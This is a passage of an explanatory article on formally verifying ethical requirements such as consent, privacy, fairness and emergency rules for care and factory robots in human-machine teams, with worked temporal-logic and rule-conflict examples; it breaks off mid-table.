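# Formal guarantees for ethical requirements in human-machine teams

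## What is a human-machine team, and what is a formal guarantee?

A human-machine team is a group of people and partly autonomous machines that share a goal, divide the work and adapt to each other. Examples include a rescue crew that searches with self-piloting drones and a household with a care robot. A formal guarantee is a proof, or an exhaustive check by software, that a mathematical model of a system has a specified property under stated assumptions. Such guarantees come from formal methods, the branch of software engineering that describes systems mathematically and reasons about those descriptions. Aerospace already has a published standard for using formal methods. The computer scientists Luckcuck and Farrell want these methods applied to autonomous machines, but warn that they do not solve every problem.

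Most such guarantees so far concern safety or correctness. An ethical concern is a worry about how people are treated, stated in ordinary language. For example, a robot should respect the autonomy of the person it helps. Engineers can derive an ethics-related requirement from this concern, which is a demand on the system's behaviour. They can then write the requirement in a formal language as a property, which is either true or false of a given model. Along the way, they usually introduce a proxy, an observable condition that stands in for the value, as a recorded "yes" stands in for autonomy. Few engineers seem to have done this for human-machine teams. For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers. They found no case studies with ethical requirements in their search.

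### In the loop, on the loop, in a team

Pfister (2025) distinguishes three arrangements in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*. With a human in the loop, the machine relies on a person to decide at key points. A search drone, for instance, would stop and ask whether the shape in the water is a swimmer. With a human on the loop, the drone decides while an operator supervises and can take control. In a human-machine team, the operator and drone work as partners toward a shared goal and adjust to each other. For example, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), who build software for rescue drones, suggest in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* that a machine could change the type and frequency of its alerts when the operator starts replying more slowly.

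Researchers disagree about how independent the machine in a team is. Cleland-Huang and colleagues expect it to remain capable of fully autonomous work. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rates the autonomy in such teams as low to medium and reserves the high rating for a related term, "human-autonomy teaming". Calling a system a human-machine team therefore specifies very little about who may do what, so a property has to specify it.

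Teaming also raises ethical problems that a simpler tool would not, because a machine needs data about a person to adapt to them. Cleland-Huang and colleagues list workload and response times among the data to collect, and eye-trackers and brain interfaces among the possible instruments. Pfister points out that data on a smart-factory worker's position, movement and breath can reveal an accident and bring help, but she also cites Amazon's use of monitoring to assess its warehouse workers' performance as an argument against collecting such data. Switching off the sensors would protect privacy but limit the machine's ability to adapt, which is much of what makes the arrangement a team.

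Authority can also shift during a mission, so whether the human is in control has to be judged at each moment rather than once for the whole mission. Mavridou and colleagues describe how this works when a robot fails. The robot usually detects the fault and puts itself into a safe mode, a human chooses the response, and both carry it out. Some of the five specialists they interviewed also wanted the robot to be able to guide or briefly overrule a person during an error or under time pressure.

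Harm can also result from how the members interact. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. A flight-control program called MCAS wrongly registered too steep an angle and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. MCAS was hardly a teammate in the sense above, and the trouble began with a wrong reading, but nobody had designed the aircraft to detect a conflict between crew and software. A check of the software alone would not cover that conflict, because it would not model the pilots' opposing actions.

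### A robot, a resident and a nurse

Suppose a home-care robot works in the flat of a woman with mild memory and mobility problems. It fetches things, reminds her to take her medicine and carries a camera. A nurse in another town can speak to her through the robot, look through the camera and take over its arm. All of this serves one goal, to keep the resident well and at home, but the resident may want the robot out of the bedroom when the nurse wants to check whether she has fallen.

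The nearest commercial product is NEO, a household robot from the American company 1X. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously in one journalist's trial. For complicated chores, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot and sees through its cameras. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner schedules each session and approves the operator's access by voice or phone, and coloured lights on the robot's head show when someone is connected. The company also promises to blur people in the camera image and let owners make rooms off-limits. SMARTmania notes that the operator could still read letters left on a table.

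### The parts of a guarantee

To guarantee something about the care robot, an engineer first writes a model, which describes the states the system can be in and the steps that lead from one to the next. The engineer then states the property to be guaranteed and lists the assumptions, for example that the microphone works. Assumptions about people belong to the human model, which covers what the human teammate may do, know or get wrong. Finally, software or a mathematician establishes whether the property holds for the model under these assumptions.

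Properties of robots usually concern the whole course of events and not just the end of it. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) has the example of an arm that must rest for thirty seconds to cool down. Engineers write such demands in temporal logic, which treats a run of the system as a sequence of states and adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

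- "always p", written G p: p is true in this state and every later one.
- "eventually p", written F p: p is true now or in some later state.
- "within 30 seconds p", written F[0,30] p: p becomes true no more than 30 seconds from now.

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 plain-language requirements for a robot that helps people to dress. They used FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into temporal logic. One requirement asked for corrective action "in a timely manner". Its formal version combines two operators and is, in essence, G (action needed → F[0,30] action applied), which means that whenever the robot needs to correct something, it does so within 30 seconds.

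### A camera that never records without consent

A very small model of the care robot tracks only whether the resident's consent stands and whether the camera is recording, which gives it four states. The property is G (recording → consent), which means "always, if the camera is recording, consent stands". In the first design, the robot checks for consent when the nurse calls and does not check again.

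| State | Consent | Camera | Next steps, first design | Next steps, repaired design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | no | off | resident says yes → Permitted | the same |
| Permitted | yes | off | resident says no → Private; nurse calls → Live | the same |
| Live | yes | recording | call ends → Permitted; resident says no → Breach | call ends → Permitted; resident says no and the camera stops → Private |
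| Breach | no | recording | call ends → Private | no step leads here |

A model checker is a program that starts from the initial state, here Private, and follows every possible step until it has covered every reachable state. On the first design it finds Breach and returns a counterexample, a run in which the property fails: Private, Permitted, Live, Breach. In this run, the resident agrees, the nurse calls, the resident changes her mind, and the camera keeps recording. In the repaired design, the camera stops in the same step in which the resident says "no". The checker now reaches only three states, and the property holds because the camera records in only one of them, where the resident's consent still stands.

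This guarantee holds only under the model's assumptions. The model lets the resident say yes or no, and the nurse call or hang up, at any moment. But it also assumes that the robot hears every "no" and that the camera stops instantly. Chakraborty and colleagues caution that "immediately" in their formulas means at the same moment in the model, and does not establish that the physical robot responds without delay. If the engineer gives the camera a separate step in which to shut down, Breach becomes possible again and the checker rejects the design. A weaker property may still be provable, such as that the camera never records for more than one second after a "no", but someone then has to decide whether one second is acceptable.

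A robot whose camera never works also satisfies the property, so designers pair a requirement about what must never happen with one about what must eventually happen. In this case, a call made while consent is in effect must eventually lead to a picture.

### The same check on a real robot

In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues checked seven properties of Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in an experimental house at the University of Hertfordshire. They translated its 31 default behaviours by hand into a model with 130,593 reachable states. Three properties were true and four false, as the researchers had expected, and no check took longer than about 12 seconds. One false property was that if a person picks "go to kitchen" on the robot's screen, the robot will eventually be in the kitchen. It is false because a more urgent behaviour, such as answering the doorbell, can take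 precedence or interrupt the trip.

That property was true in an earlier model of the same robot. The earlier model included a person, whose choices were the only unpredictable element. The doorbell never rang, and there were no priorities or interruptions. The later model has no person, but the doorbell, the fridge door and the television can change at any moment. Both checks were correct, but the two guarantees depend on different models and assumptions. Someone told only that "the robot obeys the command" had been verified would not know which model and assumptions were used.

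Model checking has an advantage over testing because it covers every run of the model, while a test covers one run of the robot. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that such machines are correct. However, the number of states in a model grows very quickly as detail is added. Dixon and colleagues limited the number in theirs by having a one-hour timer advance in quarter-hour steps.

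Deductive proof, or theorem proving, derives a property from a description of the system by logical steps, and can handle systems with infinitely many states. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes a proof that a ground rover keeps its distance from fixed and moving obstacles, in which the software found 85% of the steps automatically. The proof would treat a passer-by as a moving obstacle.

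Probabilistic model checking attaches probabilities to the steps in a model and computes how likely a property is to hold. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), a study of a robot that hands objects to a person, the checker returned a probability of 0.8803785717422283 for one requirement. That precision applies to the model, in which the robot judges its partner by gaze, pressure and location. Some of the model's inputs were much rougher. For example, the two seconds that the gripper takes to let go came from a consultation with the robot's users. The model also had no proximity sensor, so the researchers could not use it to check whether the hand stays below 250 mm per second within 10 cm of a person, and left that to simulation and experiment.

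Runtime monitoring checks only the current run of a system rather than every possible run. A monitor is software that checks the running system against the property and reports violations. A monitor that also changes the system's actions to keep the property true is called an enforcer.

### The right product, and at which stage

All of these methods are forms of verification, which means checking whether a system or a model meets its written requirements. Validation means checking whether those requirements are the ones people wanted. Luckcuck cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's questions for the two checks: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

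A checker helps only indirectly with validation. In the dressing study, one source requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which covers only stopping. As Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge, the formula does not preserve the difference, and a robot could pass a check of the first requirement that leaves out listening. The 30 seconds that replaced "timely" came from a domain expert's laboratory experience, which is a sensible source, but the expert is not the person being dressed. A checker is similarly limited for requirements that begin as SLEEC rules, which are "when, then, unless" rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. In the camera example, the checker works with a consent flag. Validation must establish whether the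 resident understood the question and whether her visiting sister agreed to anything.

The timing of the check also matters. At design time, engineers have a model but no particular home. When the robot is deployed in a flat, someone has to check the assumptions there: whether the microphone picks up a quiet voice from the bedroom, who may log in as the nurse, and how the robot is set when it is first switched on. The initial setting is easy to neglect. When Chakraborty and colleagues used software to test whether any robot could satisfy all their requirements together, many of the failures occurred at the first moment because the requirements did not specify the starting condition. If an installer leaves the consent flag at "yes", the repaired camera design still satisfies its property in every state, even though nobody has asked the resident.

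During execution, the world may differ from the model, which Luckcuck calls the reality gap. In his example, designers model-check that an autonomous vehicle keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. A monitor then watches the road, and if another vehicle comes closer than the model allows for, the car makes a safe stop. Sensors can measure that distance. One of the questions Pfister sets for her doctoral research is how to verify and validate, while a system runs, that it respects the human values its designers specified. In the resident's flat, a monitor that reads the robot's consent flag would detect a camera that ignores the flag, but it would miss a "no" that the robot never heard.

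## Which ethical concerns can be written as properties to check?

Engineers who want to turn consent, privacy or fairness into a checkable property have few worked examples to copy. The taxonomy that Mavridou and colleagues published in July 2026 gives an idea of what engineers write down instead. They sorted their 361 requirements into six broad categories and 21 narrower ones, then tried the scheme on 448 more from 19 other sources in fields including aerospace, healthcare and social robots. All 448 fitted a broad category, and 412 also fitted a narrower one. Communication and decision support was the largest category both times (100 and 131 requirements), and monitoring of the team's performance was the smallest (9 and 21).

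None of the categories is about ethics, and the search found no ethical case studies, but it was not designed to find any. The researchers combined terms such as "human-robot team" with "requirement", "specification", "standard" and "safety", and they excluded conceptual frameworks that had no specific requirements. Some of the requirements they collected also serve an ethical concern, although they are not labelled as ethical. For example, a NASA standard requires decision aids to explain their advice and the consequences of possible actions, which helps people decide for themselves. The gap in ethical requirements is therefore probably smaller than it looks, but an engineer would still have to work out which concern each requirement serves before writing a property for it.

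The property also depends on what a checker must examine to find a violation. One run of the system is enough to show that a robot recorded someone without asking, but usually not enough to show that private data leaked into a report.

### Consent and explanations

The camera property G (recording → consent) requires consent at every moment the camera records. An engineer might instead require that the robot not record until the resident has said yes, written ¬recording W yes. The operator W, "weak until", means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. A resident who never agrees is therefore never filmed. But the formula doesn't restrict the robot after her first yes, so if she changes her mind a week later, the robot can keep recording and still satisfy it. Both formulas are reasonable translations of "ask before you record", but only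 G (recording → consent) protects her right to withdraw.

Demands about timing and order are common in care. In a study of a dressing robot, Chakraborty and colleagues found that 70.1% of the distinct formal requirements used either "immediately" or "before".

A duty to explain can also be a property of a single run. If the resident asks why the robot wants her to sit down, the robot should answer within ten seconds: G (asks why → F[0,10] explanation). The deadline lets an observer tell, ten seconds after the question, whether the robot has complied. Without it, a robot that has been silent for an hour has not yet violated the property, because it might still answer later.

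Mavridou and colleagues include existing reusable patterns for explanation requirements in their taxonomy. Each of their two collections has 23 requirements about the transparency of decisions. Because confused people do not always ask for an explanation, Mavridou and colleagues also point to a 2025 catalogue by Deters and colleagues of signs that a user may need one. Using these signs would improve the left side of the formula, but the right side is harder because someone still has to decide what counts as an explanation. If any spoken sentence counts, the robot can satisfy the formula by answering "because of your settings."

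### Privacy as a comparison between runs

Suppose a warehouse robot reads the packers' heart rates so that it can slow down when someone gets tired. Pfister notes that monitoring fatigue requires this kind of sensitive data. The packers accept this on the condition that their supervisor learns nothing about their heart rates. One day the supervisor's screen recommends moving a packer to lighter work. To find out whether the recommendation depended on her heart rate, the engineer has to know both what happened in this run and what the screen would have shown if her heart rate had been different and everything else the same.

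The property for this is called non-interference. For a system without randomness, it can be written as follows:

for all runs r and r′ whose inputs differ only in heart rates: G (screen in r = screen in r′)

An ordinary model checker can test this if the engineer puts two copies of the model side by side, gives them different heart rates and checks whether their screens ever differ. The combined model is much larger. The Care-O-bot model had 130,593 reachable states, so two copies could have up to about 17 billion combined states.

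Non-interference is often too strict for a team. When the robot slows down for a tired packer, she packs fewer parcels, so her heart rate affects the screen if it shows parcels per hour. The engineer could remove the parcel count from the screen, list it as a permitted exception, or allow a limited amount of leakage.

Differential privacy sets such a limit for systems that add random noise to what they publish. Suppose the warehouse publishes how many packers had a fatigue alert in each shift. Let D be the readings from one shift, and let D′ be the same readings with one packer's data changed. A publishing procedure M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

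Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one packer's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.105, so a result that had a 10% chance with one set of readings has at most about an 11% chance with the other.

The limit weakens as the warehouse publishes more shifts. The factors for separate shifts multiply, so their parameters add. Over 20 shifts, the parameters total 20 × 0.1 = 2.0, and the bound on the ratio becomes e² ≈ 7.4. If a supervisor knows everyone else's readings and thinks two accounts of a packer's month are equally likely, the published numbers could raise the probability of one account to the level in the last column.

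| Shifts published | Total ε | Bound on the probability ratio | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 88% |

These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be smaller. But "ε = 0.1" sounds very private, and a company could truthfully advertise it even though the guarantee for a month of work allows 88%. A useful guarantee therefore has to include the period it covers.

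The added noise is also a bigger problem for small teams. The standard way to publish a count with ε = 0.1 adds noise with an average size of 10, which hardly matters for a site with 2,000 packers but would make the number close to useless for a crew of twelve. Keeping the whole month at ε = 0.1 would mean ε = 0.005 per shift, and noise with an average size of 200. The robot that works next to the packer also cannot use a very noisy version of her heart rate if it is supposed to react to her. Differential privacy is thus better suited to data that leaves the team than to data inside it. It also does not stop the supervisor from inferring things about a packer from everyone else's data. If he sees from the published numbers that night shifts exhaust nearly all the packers, he can guess that she is tired too, even if she never wore a sensor.

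### A minimum share for each teammate

A factory robot brings engine parts to two workers, one fast and one slow. If it only maximises output, it may soon stop serving the slow one. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce an algorithm that guarantees each person a minimum share of the resources.

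The algorithm is based on a standard method for choosing between options of unknown quality, in this case teammates, called a multi-armed bandit after the slot machine. The ordinary version estimates each person's skill from past results, adds a bonus for people it has tried less often, and picks the person with the highest total. Claure and colleagues reserve some turns in advance. With two workers and a minimum share v of 25%, each worker gets one reserved turn in every block of four, and the ordinary method assigns the other two.

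If nᵢ is the number of turns that person i has had after t turns, the guarantee is:

G (nᵢ/t ≥ v − 1/t)

The 1/t is there because turns come in whole numbers. After 30 turns with v = 25%, each worker has had at least seven. The guarantee holds at every point in every run, so a slow worker does not have to wait until the end of the day to catch up. The researchers also give a random version, in which each person has at least probability v of getting each turn. This guarantee is weaker, since with v = 25% the probability that a worker gets no parts for ten turns can be as high as 5.6%.

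The researchers also prove a bound on performance. For T turns and K people, the expected loss grows in the worst case roughly as √(T·K·ln T), so the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero. They measure this loss against the best possible use of the unreserved turns, so it excludes the output the team gives up by reserving turns for the slower worker. For the bound, they also assume that each person's skill stays fixed apart from random variation. The minimum share doesn't need this assumption because it follows from the schedule alone.

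Claure and colleagues used a version of Tetris in which two players share a board to study how people react. They recruited 290 people online and analysed data from 282. On each of 30 turns, the algorithm decided who controlled the next seven pieces, guaranteeing each player a minimum share of 25%, 33% or 50%. At 50%, the players alternated. Weaker players in the pairs trusted the system more on average at 33% than at 25% (p = 0.037), but the difference between 50% and 25% was not significant (p = 0.061). The paper reports p = 0.025 for the overall comparison, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.045, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

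Ratings of fairness did not differ significantly between the three conditions. But in the 25% condition, weaker players rated the division as less fair to themselves than stronger players did (3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale). One participant noticed that the better player got more turns and commented, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair." Team scores did not fall significantly as the shares became more equal, although the researchers had expected them to.

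The study left out a condition with no minimum share because, in pilot games, it had produced a similar division to the 25% condition. The study therefore compares larger and smaller guarantees but does not test whether a guarantee is better than none. Scores also rose over time in two of the three conditions, which conflicts with the performance bound's assumption that skill is fixed. The researchers argue that this rise did not drive their results.

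The larger disagreement is about what fairness means. Claure and colleagues mention a definition by Joseph and colleagues under which an algorithm must not favour a worse option over a better one. By that definition, reserving turns for the slower worker is unfair. People have to choose which of the two properties to require, though software can check either.

### What a machine owes after a breach

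If the care robot records the resident after she has said no, the property G (recording → consent) is false for that run, whatever the robot does later. The verdict is the same whether the robot stops, deletes the video and tells her, or sends the video to her sister.

The engineer can add a second property, G (breach → F[0,60] deleted), to require deletion within a minute. Testing the two properties together gives the same result as testing the first alone, because a run without a breach satisfies the second automatically, and a run with a breach fails the pair whether or not the robot deletes the video. Checking the second property separately works for one duty with one remedy, but a robot that records and then deletes the video in time satisfies it just as fully as one that never records.

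Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, separates what happens from what ought to happen. Oφ means "φ is obligatory", Pφ means "φ is permitted", and O¬φ means "φ is forbidden". In the usual interpretation, every state has a set of ideal alternatives in which all duties are met, and Oφ is true if φ holds in all of them. O¬breach can therefore remain true during a breach. Engineers can combine these operators with temporal ones. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) does this for research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, class a machine's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and run a model checker on the result.

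Standard deontic logic has trouble with exactly the duties that follow a breach, however. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about this in 1963. A version for the care robot has four statements, where r means that the robot records without consent and a means that it apologises:

- The robot ought not to record without consent: O¬r.
- It ought to be that if it does not record, it does not apologise: O(¬r → ¬a).
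- If it does record, it ought to apologise: r → Oa.
- It records: r.

The first two statements imply that the robot ought not to apologise, and the last two imply that it ought to. Standard deontic logic does not allow contradictory obligations, so the four statements are inconsistent, although each is sensible. The engineer could remove the contradiction by rewriting the third as O(r → a), but this makes the statement empty. The robot records in none of the ideal alternatives, so "if it records, then ..." is true in all of them whatever comes next, and the logic would equally support O(r → it posts the video online).

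Logicians have proposed fixes. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites a 2022 revision of a logic that Carmo and Jones designed for such "contrary-to-duty" obligations. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that automates several deontic logics that, according to the paper, can handle these cases.

### A test on court and loan data

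Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, add "always", "eventually" and "until" to standard deontic logic and apply the result to fairness. Their axioms include that an ethical system is always fair and that a biased system is not ethical. They prove that a system which ever loses its fairness eventually violates ethics. Because the first axiom requires fairness at every moment, a system that becomes unfair stops being ethical, even though the wording of one theorem appears to allow for repair by letting an ethical system be unfair for a while and fair afterwards. The axioms include no duty towards the people the system treated unfairly.

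Under another axiom, any system is ethical if outside software explains its decisions. Together with the fairness axiom, this implies that every system with such software is always fair, which I doubt anyone believes.

Priya T.V. and Rao tested two datasets against five properties each using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can be true together. One dataset contains loan decisions, and the other contains scores from COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers report that COMPAS fails three properties and the loan system fails two, and they conclude that neither is ethical. The formulas do not support this conclusion well, as the loan properties show.

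| Loan property in words | Reported result | What the formula amounts to on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant gets a decision | holds | the loan is approved or not approved, which is true of everyone |
| Applicants who meet the financial criteria get the loan | holds | everyone above a threshold for credit score or income is approved |
| Similar applicants get the same outcome | fails | some pair with similar scores and incomes got different outcomes |
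| No decisions based on sensitive attributes | fails | every applicant ought to be a woman who was refused |
| Rejected applicants can appeal | holds | the algorithm treats "rejected" and "can appeal" as the same thing |

The formula in the fourth row is ¬P(η → δ), where η is supposed to mean that the system considers sensitive attributes and δ that it approves the loan. In the data, η is true whenever the applicant is female. "Not permitted" means that the opposite is obligatory, and "if η then δ" is false only when η is true and δ is false. So the formula is equivalent to O(η ∧ ¬δ), which means that each applicant ought to be a woman whose loan was refused. Any approved loan violates the formula, however fair the lender is.

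One of the failed COMPAS properties has a similar problem. It is meant to require assessments that do not use sensitive attributes. But the researchers represent "assessment" with a data column that marks people who reoffended, and "sensitive attributes" with whether the person is African-American. The formula then requires everyone who is not African-American to have reoffended. The failure of this property is therefore not evidence that COMPAS treats people unfairly, though it may well do so. The printed algorithms also introduce "permitted" and "obligatory" without giving Z3 any rules for what these words mean.

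The third loan property is sensible, and one pair of applicants is enough to violate it. The researchers interpret the failure as a disparity between men and women, but the formula does not mention gender, so the pair could be two women.

To check whether a lender decides by gender, an engineer would compare two runs in which only the applicant's gender differs. Priya T.V. and Rao define this comparison, which they call counterfactual fairness, but they state that their tests use only recorded decisions. Each applicant appears in those records with one gender, so the comparison needs access to the system that makes the decisions. Similarly, a manager who has only the old rotas cannot check whether software assigns night shifts to nurses by age, because that would require running the software again with one nurse's age changed.

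### Dignity and trust

No sensor measures dignity, so engineers have to choose conditions that usually go with it. For a robot that helps the resident to wash and dress, one candidate condition is G (undressed → camera off). This property is worth having, but a robot could satisfy it and still pull her arm into a sleeve without speaking to her, or discuss her with the nurse as if she were not in the room. The property can also work against her if she falls in the shower, because she may prefer being seen on camera to lying there alone.

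The choice of proxy matters even when the reasoning after it is flawless. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a program that compares possible actions by the ethical properties they violate. The paper's illustrative list of eight properties includes autonomy, privacy and non-manipulation, but not dignity. In one example, an assistant can either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and let the user decide. The program picks the second option if someone or something has already labelled the first as manipulative. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that if this label is wrong, a formally correct decision may still be inappropriate.

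Their labels are also either true or false, so they do not record how serious a violation is. Whether the care robot tells a visitor when the resident goes to bed or sends her medical file to an insurer, it counts as one privacy violation. Their ranking of privacy below physical harm does not solve this, because it compares different properties, not the severity of two violations of the same property.

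Trust has several possible proxies. Claure and colleagues asked players a single question about how much they trusted the system to distribute the Tetris pieces well. The answer covers only one task and does not show whether the trust was deserved. If a company required an average rating of at least five out of seven, its designers might reach it by making the robot sound more confident. Another proxy is how often people override the machine. If they rarely do, it could be because they trust it, but also because they are tired, afraid of being blamed or unable to find the override button.

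The specialists whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed also found it difficult to specify observable signs of trust, and the taxonomy has no category for trust. Many of the requirements instead cover what the robot shows people, such as its current state and any decline in its performance, so that they can adjust their trust to its reliability. An engineer can check this with a property such as G (performance drops → F[0,5] warning shown). But this property covers only the robot, so it holds even if nobody is watching the screen where the warning appears.

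## Where do the rules come from, and do they say what people meant?

Most of the properties so far began with an engineer's guess about what a resident or a warehouse packer would want. Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to involve more people. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers can start from general principles and work towards a set of "when, then, unless" SLEEC rules. Software can then check whether the rules are consistent with each other. People still have to judge whether the rules express what the group meant, and in experiments people have done badly at similar judgements.

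### From a principle to a rule about curtains

Townsend and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps someone dress at home. They first agree on principles, taking seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and adding others, such as autonomy and privacy, from laws, professional codes and ethics guidelines. They do not rank the principles, because they think the importance of each depends on the situation.

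A principle such as autonomy is too general for a robot to follow, so the group chooses proxies for it. Two proxies for autonomy are obtaining the user's assent and following her instructions. The group then matches the proxies with the robot's capabilities (what it can sense or do). This robot can recognise speech and operate the curtains, so one preliminary rule is that it opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

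The group then looks for situations in which the rule would do harm. If the user is undressed, opening the curtains respects her autonomy but exposes her to the street. The group decides which matters more and adds a defeater, the "unless" part of the rule. A defeater can raise new concerns, so the group keeps reviewing the rule until nobody has another objection. In the final version, if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why, but opens them if she is highly distressed.

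Each defeater requires the robot to know more about her. To tell whether she is undressed, it probably has to use a camera, so a rule that protects her privacy from the neighbours reduces her privacy from the robot. Townsend and colleagues also point out that a robot that detects distress may have a legal duty to tell her so, citing the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time.

The method has no formula for weighing autonomy against privacy. Townsend and colleagues expect some disagreements to remain however long people discuss them, and warn that privacy rules do not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. The result therefore depends heavily on who takes part. For example, a group in which nobody needs help dressing might never think of the distressed user.

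### A fire, a fall and a refusal

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, build this method into a process with five stages:

1. Developers list what the machine can sense and do.
2. Stakeholders write the rules.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults.
4. Developers build the rules into the machine.
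5. Software checks a model of the machine against the rules.

If a stage fails and nobody can fix the problem, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because it keeps a machine that would violate people's norms out of their homes.

The example is ALMI, a prototype robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a pasta dish and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose these tasks.

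The rules have the form "when something happens, then respond within a certain time, unless a condition holds, in which case respond differently". Names that start with a capital letter are events, which happen at an instant, and those that start with a small letter are measures, which the robot can read when it needs them.

| Rule | When | Then | Unless | In that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
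| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | | |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents | no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

If the user is busy at lunchtime, R1 requires the robot to put off the reminder but not to give it later. The robot can therefore obey R1 and still let her miss lunch, although the developers added the meal reminder because people with cognitive impairments may forget to eat.

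R2 and R3 can contradict each other. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and immediately tells the robot not to call anyone. R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, so the robot breaks a rule whatever it does.

An alarm at minute s requires a call between s and s + 2. The robot cannot comply if the ban covers this whole period, so the rules clash when s + 2 ≤ 4, meaning when the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. This condition follows from the rules in the paper's table, but Calinescu and colleagues do not report it. Their explanation describes a three-minute ban and an alarm within three minutes of the fall, which does not match the table. With a three-minute ban, the rules would clash only if the alarm sounded within one minute of the fall.

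They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The next table, also calculated from the rules, compares the two versions.

| Alarm sounds | R2 requires a call between | With a 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | minutes 0 and 2 | no permitted time | after minute 1 |
| Minute 1 | minutes 1 and 3 | no permitted time | after minute 1 |
| Minute 2 | minutes 2 and 4 | no permitted time | at once |
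| Minute 3 | minutes 3 and 5 | after minute 4 | at once |

The shorter ban removes the conflict, as would any ban shorter than R2's two-minute deadline. But if the alarm sounds just as the user falls and refuses help, the robot has to wait a minute before it reports the fire. Under R3, her refusal also holds for only a minute, after which the robot may call an ambulance against her will.

Part of the problem is the vocabulary. R2 and R3 both use the event CallEmergencySupport, but someone who refuses an ambulance for a bruised hip has not refused the fire brigade. If the rules had separate events for the two calls, they would not conflict, and nobody would have to shorten her refusal.

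R3 also fails when the user is unconscious. She cannot assent, so "not humanAssents" is true, and R3 forbids the call for four minutes and does not require one afterwards. Calinescu and colleagues call this over-restriction, because the rule prevents something the robot is there to do. R3 treats the absence of a "yes" as a "no", which is safe for a camera, since it stays off if the resident is silent, but dangerous for someone unconscious on the floor.

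The repaired rule, R3′, adds a measure called userResponsive. The robot now holds back from calling only if the user is responsive and does not assent, and only for one minute. This requires a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether she responds. Developers must then decide what counts as a response. If she only groans and the robot counts this as a response without assent, R3′ forbids a call for a minute and never requires one.

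### What the checkers look for

Calinescu and colleagues describe two ways to find such faults automatically. In one, a toolkit translates each rule into tock-CSP, a language that describes a process by the events it can take part in. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker called FDR then compares the rules in pairs.

R2 and R3 conflict when the user falls and refuses help, the smoke alarm sounds immediately, and two tocks pass, each standing for a minute. R2 does not allow a third tock before the call, but R3 does not allow the call before a fourth tock, so no next step is possible. FDR also detects redundant rules. For example, a rule that the robot must call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant, because R2 already requires a call within two.

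Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose a robot must call either the nurse or the user's daughter after a fall, may not call the nurse at night, and may not call the daughter without the user's assent. If the user falls at night and has not assented, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

The other method examines the whole set at once. It translates the rules into first-order logic, which can describe objects and their relations, and treats each event as an object with a time. A program called LEGOS then searches for a combination of events that satisfies all the formulas together. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool based on this program, lists five kinds of fault. For the care robot, they could look like this:

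| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | triggering the rule always leads to a violation | a new rule forbids calls for five minutes after a smoke alarm, although R2 requires one |
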